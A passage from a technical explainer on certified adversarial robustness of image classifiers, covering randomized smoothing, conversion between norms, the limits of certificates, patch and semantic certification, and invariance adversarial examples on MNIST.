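| MNIST | 784 | 0.018 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.009 | 2.3 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 0.0013 | 0.33 |

On ImageNet, the guaranteed L∞ ball is so small that the only 8-bit file in it is the original. The L2 ball contains many altered files. An attacker can change a single value by 127 grey levels, or about 16,000 values by one level each, and stay inside it.

Converting in the other direction gives even less. An L∞ radius of 8/255 guarantees an L2 radius of only the same size, about 0.031, because an attacker allowed a larger L2 change could change a single pixel value by more than 8/255. A CIFAR-10 network certified at an L∞ radius of 8/255 therefore can't be ranked against one certified at an L2 radius of 0.5, since neither guarantee implies the other.

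*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a critique of how researchers present certification, gives a general formula for converting a radius between norms. A radius r in the Lp norm guarantees a radius of r·d^(1/q − 1/p) in the Lq norm when q is larger than p, where d is the number of values in the image. Setting p = 2 and q = ∞ gives r/√d.

Converting an L2 radius to an L∞ radius never overstates the guarantee, but often understates it. In the three-pixel example, the nearest image of class B is about 0.147 away in the L2 norm, which guarantees an L∞ radius of 0.147/√3 ≈ 0.085. The true L∞ distance is about 0.105. Most of the gap arises because the formula counts the first pixel, even though that pixel doesn't affect the scores. It is better, where possible, to certify directly in the norm that matters for the attack.

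### Randomized smoothing

Many L2 radii come from randomized smoothing, a method that needs no analysis of the network's units. It turns an existing network, the base classifier, into a new one. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the picture, runs the base classifier on each, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer stays the same within an L2 radius of

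r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each value, pA is the probability that the base classifier assigns a noisy copy to the most likely class, and pB is the same probability for the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) ≈ 2.

The three-pixel network can serve as the base classifier. When its pixels are positive, it chooses A exactly when 0.6·x3 − 0.5·x2 is above zero. On the clean picture this quantity is 0.115. With σ = 0.1, noise gives it a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(0.6² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.078, so zero lies 1.47 standard deviations below the average. The network therefore assigns about 93% of noisy copies to A and 7% to B, and the radius is

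r = 0.05 × (1.47 + 1.47) = 0.147

The certified radius matches the true L2 distance to class B here because the boundary is a straight line. For two classes, the proof uses the worst case among all base classifiers with the same pA on the original picture, which is the one whose probability for A drops the most when the picture moves. This classifier is linear, with its boundary at right angles to the move. After a move of length r, its probability for A drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is below σ·Φ⁻¹(pA). Base classifiers with curved boundaries may be safe well beyond the certified radius.

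Nobody can compute pA exactly for a real network, so the method estimates it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and replaced pA with a lower confidence limit, allowing a 0.1% chance of error. In the example, about 92,950 copies would be classified as A. The lower limit would then be about 0.927, and the certified radius about 0.145.

The certificate is therefore probabilistic. In a test of 10,000 pictures, up to ten false certificates would be expected. Zonotope and branch-and-bound proofs have no such built-in error rate, although bugs and rounding errors can still make them wrong for the deployed program.

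The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the lower limit for pA is only about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A plot of certified accuracy therefore drops abruptly to zero at that radius, but the drop doesn't mean the classifier becomes fragile there.

#### What the user has to run

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so someone who certifies a network this way and then deploys the base classifier has no guarantee. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one picture and 0.15 seconds to classify one with 100 noisy copies. The smoothed classifier abstains when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of pictures with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

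An attacker may be able to make the classifier abstain most of the time by using a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, which can leave the two leading classes almost tied. The radius protects only against wrong answers, and in some systems getting no answer is nearly as harmful.

Smoothing has the great advantage of working with networks of any size. In 2019 it was the only certified defence shown to be feasible on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of pictures at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. The classifier used for the 0.5 radius was correct on 67% of clean pictures, and the one used for 3.0 was correct on 44%. These percentages come from 500 pictures, so the 49% has a margin of error of about four points.

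### Brightening and FGSM bounds are not radii

A certified radius covers all directions, while a brightening bound or an FGSM segment bound covers only some. Papers use the same letters for all three. The table gives the largest possible bound of each kind for the three-pixel network and the picture (0.6, 0.85, 0.9).

| Kind of bound | Value | L∞ radius that it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Brightening | 1 | none |
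| FGSM segment | 0.192 | none |
| L2 radius | 0.147 | 0.085 |
| L∞ radius | 0.105 | 0.105 |

All four results describe the same classifier on the same picture. Someone who ranked them by size would prefer the brightening result, but no formula can convert it into a radius, because every ball around the original picture includes slightly darker pictures, which the brightening result doesn't cover.

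Radii convert into the other two kinds of bound. An L∞ radius of r implies a brightening bound and an FGSM segment bound of at least r. The conversion from an L2 radius depends on the number of free pixels. If k pixels can brighten, the change has an L2 size of at most δ·√k, so the AI2 example with 84 free pixels and δ = 0.085 lies within an L2 radius of 0.085 × √84 ≈ 0.78. A table that compares verifiers for different regions should therefore convert the radii and leave a cell blank where no conversion exists.

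### Certified does not mean correct

Cullen and colleagues argue that a user should not trust an incoming picture just because a verifier gives it a large radius. The certificate only bounds the distance from the submitted picture to the nearest change of class, and does not show whether the class is right. For example, a classifier that gives every picture the same label is useless, but its certified radius is unlimited.

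A certificate also doesn't show whether someone has already attacked the picture. The three-pixel network assigns (0.6, 1, 0.6) to B. An attacker can produce this image by changing each pixel of the clean picture by at most 0.3. The nearest image of class A is about 0.127 away in the L∞ norm, so a sound verifier could certify the attacked picture at a larger radius than the original's 0.105. A user who sees only "class B, radius 0.127" has no reason to be suspicious. Cullen and colleagues prove in general that attacked pictures can receive certificates, and call the problem "detection without distinction".

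Other papers have raised the same concern. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) concluded that certificates, though mathematically rigorous, are not always good indicators of robustness or accuracy. *MRCert* (2026) presents a defence against patches, which are small areas of an image that an attacker may alter at will. It warns that when a classifier mislabels the clean image, an attacker can craft a patched version that is also misclassified but still certified. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), by Cullen, Liu and colleagues, found that releasing certificates can reduce security because they can help attackers.

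The 2025 critique adds that practitioners lack clear criteria for choosing between certification schemes, and that the word "guaranteed" can lead users to expect more than has been proved. Nobody appears to have published a direct reply.

#### What a certificate does secure

The critique is right about certificates for incoming pictures of unknown origin, but it applies less to certified accuracy, which counts only correctly classified pictures. If certified accuracy is 60% at some radius, an attacker with that budget must fail on about 60% of pictures from the same source, whichever attack they use. This holds even if the user doesn't run the verifier after deployment, as long as future pictures resemble the test set.

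This guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. By 2018, researchers had used better attacks to show that 18 defences were less robust than their developers had reported, but a better attack can't overturn a valid proof of robustness.

Checking certificates at deployment can also help if the system rejects inputs with small certified radii, though a large radius doesn't prove that a picture is unaltered. Two certified balls with different classes cannot overlap. If the original picture has a radius of r and the system rejects every input with a radius below ρ, an attacker must therefore move the picture by at least r + ρ to get a wrong answer accepted. For the three-pixel example with ρ = 0.1, the minimum rises from 0.105 to about 0.205. The filter also rejects genuine pictures near a boundary, and an attacker can deliberately cause rejections, as with abstentions in smoothing.

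### Attackers who don't stay in the ball

All of these guarantees assume that the attacker's change to the image is small in some norm. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for real systems where this assumption makes sense. They sorted attackers by what each can submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
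| A changed picture that nobody can tell from the original | no compelling case found |
| Any changed version that keeps the content | a pirated boxing match, cropped or filmed from a screen |
| Anything that does not look suspicious | a disguise worn past guards and a face recognition camera |
| Anything that carries the required message | spam in the form of an image |
| Anything at all | a fake face shown to a stolen phone |

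Only the first row resembles a small norm ball, and even there the fit is poor. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hardly noticeable but is a large change in any of the usual norms. On an MNIST digit, the shift turns some black pixels at the edge of a stroke white, which is an L∞ change of nearly 1. A slight rotation has the same effect. Patches also fall far outside the usual balls. A square patch 16 pixels wide on a colour picture covers 768 values and can change the picture by up to √768 ≈ 28 in L2 norm, compared with the radii of 0.5 to 3 that Cohen and colleagues certified.

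The most common motivating example in the field is an altered stop sign that a self-driving car fails to recognise. Gilmer and colleagues point out that such an attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. That would be cheaper, require no knowledge of machine learning, and work in any light. Signs also blow over in storms, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. They think a classifier is not obviously better if it withstands invisible perturbations but recognises ordinary signs less reliably.

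Attackers need not limit themselves to small changes. This is a serious objection to certified training, which at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 lowered one network's clean accuracy by about 20 points. Small-ball certificates are still relevant because an attacker may also choose a small change, so a certificate closes one of several routes. Whether this is worth the lost accuracy depends on how easy the other routes are. A robustness percentage doesn't measure that, so someone who knows the system has to assess it.

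A better response is to certify the changes that a plausible attacker would make. The brightness and contrast study of the Airbus prototype did this for lighting, and *MRCert* does it for patches. *MRCert* also issues certificates after deployment for pictures that an attacker has already patched. On ImageNet, its guaranteed certification rate for patched pictures is higher than that of a rival method, VOT, by 8.2% for 16-pixel patches and 3.5% for 32-pixel ones. For clean pictures, its rate is higher by 6.9% at the smaller size but lower by 1.7% at the larger one. Patch certification is therefore possible on ImageNet, but the result depends on the size of the patch, which an attacker can increase.

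### Certifying brightness through a generative model

Some changes, such as turning a face or adding clouds to a sky, are hard to write as a formula for pixels. *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proposes AuditAI, a system that describes such changes with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic pictures. An encoder converts the picture into a list of numbers called a latent code. The generative model can turn this code back into a picture, and the classifier makes its prediction from the same code. If one direction in the code corresponds to brightness, a verifier can let the code vary along that direction by up to ε and check that the prediction stays the same. The verifier only has to analyse the part of the classifier after the encoder.

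In one test, the classifier decides whether a picture of a tower shows green vegetation, and the specification allows the scene's brightness to vary. Verification failed for about 1% of test pictures at ε = 0.5, 35% at ε = 1.5 and 54% at ε = 3. This ε measures distance in the latent code, so it can't be compared with a pixel budget or with the δ of a brightening region.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues then checked whether these certificates hold when someone changes the brightness of the actual pixels. They report that 96 of 1,000 certified pictures could be successfully attacked at ε = 0.5 and 85 at ε = 1.5. They conclude that the certificates are robust, since more than 90% survived.

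The count of 96 attackable pictures probably overstates the real failures. The team did not run an attack. They used CROWN-IBP, a verifier that combines interval and linear bounds, to decide whether a picture was attackable. CROWN-IBP is incomplete, which means it can fail to prove that a safe picture is safe. If the team counted every picture it could not prove safe, some of the 96 may have no misclassified version. The difference between 96 and 85 is also too small to show that a larger ε helps.

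Even so, a certificate that leaves up to 9.6% of cases open is a proof only about latent codes. It extends to pixels only if the encoder maps a brighter picture to a code within the certified range, which has not been proven.

The system weakens the guarantee further at deployment. It uses the average and standard deviation of the ranges certified for individual training pictures to set one overall range. The user encodes a new picture and checks whether its brightness value falls within that range. But the new picture can differ from every training picture in its other latent values, so passing the check does not mean that a proof covers it. The check is still useful as a warning that a picture is unlike the training data.

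### When the perturbation changes the true label

A larger certified radius is better for a correctly classified picture only until the certified region includes pictures that belong to another class. A classifier that keeps its answer throughout such a region must get those pictures wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call them invariance adversarial examples. The true label changes and the prediction does not, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

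The L∞ budgets common on MNIST are large enough for an attacker to change which digit people see. With ε = 0.4, an attacker can darken a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and brighten the black background from 0 to 0.4, which reduces the contrast between them to a fifth of its original value. The attacker can use such changes to fade parts of the old digit and draw faint strokes of a new one.

Tramèr and colleagues produced such pictures in two ways. In the first, a program searched the training set for the most similar image of a different class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and changed the digit to look more like it within the budget. In the second, one of the researchers altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. An attempt succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

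| L∞ budget | Label changed, by program | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They gave the pictures made at ε = 0.4 to a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at that budget. The network returned the original label for 96% of the 100 pictures from the program, as expected from its certificates, but it agreed with the people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). It agreed with them on 12% of the 50 pictures made by hand, about as often as random guessing among ten digits. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed an answer that people considered wrong.

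The best MNIST methods now reach certified accuracies of about 94% at ε = 0.3. If a person can change the true label of 26% of digits within the ball, at least 20% of all test digits must be both certified and changeable. For these digits, the certificate guarantees that the classifier makes a mistake somewhere in the ball. The 26% comes from only 50 digits, so the overlap could be considerably smaller or larger, but raising certified accuracy from 94% towards 100% at this budget would not clearly be an improvement.

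Lowering the budget doesn't fully solve the problem. For any picture, some changes that people ignore are larger in the norm than others that alter the label. A ball small enough to exclude every change that alters the label also excludes some harmless changes, which may still fool the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure without this defect is as hard as the classification task itself. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits made robust networks agree with people more often, but those trained for large budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

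On colour photographs, the usual budgets are further below the size of change that misleads people. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, about three times the standard budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, a change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a patterned shower curtain. Hiding a small object, however, may take only a small L2 change.

A brightening region can also be too large. At δ = 1 every pixel may rise to white, so someone could turn a 3 into an 8 by drawing the missing strokes. The region also contains the completely white picture, whatever the original was, so a digit classifier with a brightening bound of 1 on every test picture would have to give all of them the same label. The three-pixel network has this bound, so it assigns even (1, 1, 1) to A. AI2's largest brightening budget, 0.085, is far from this point because it does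 not allow changes to the black background.
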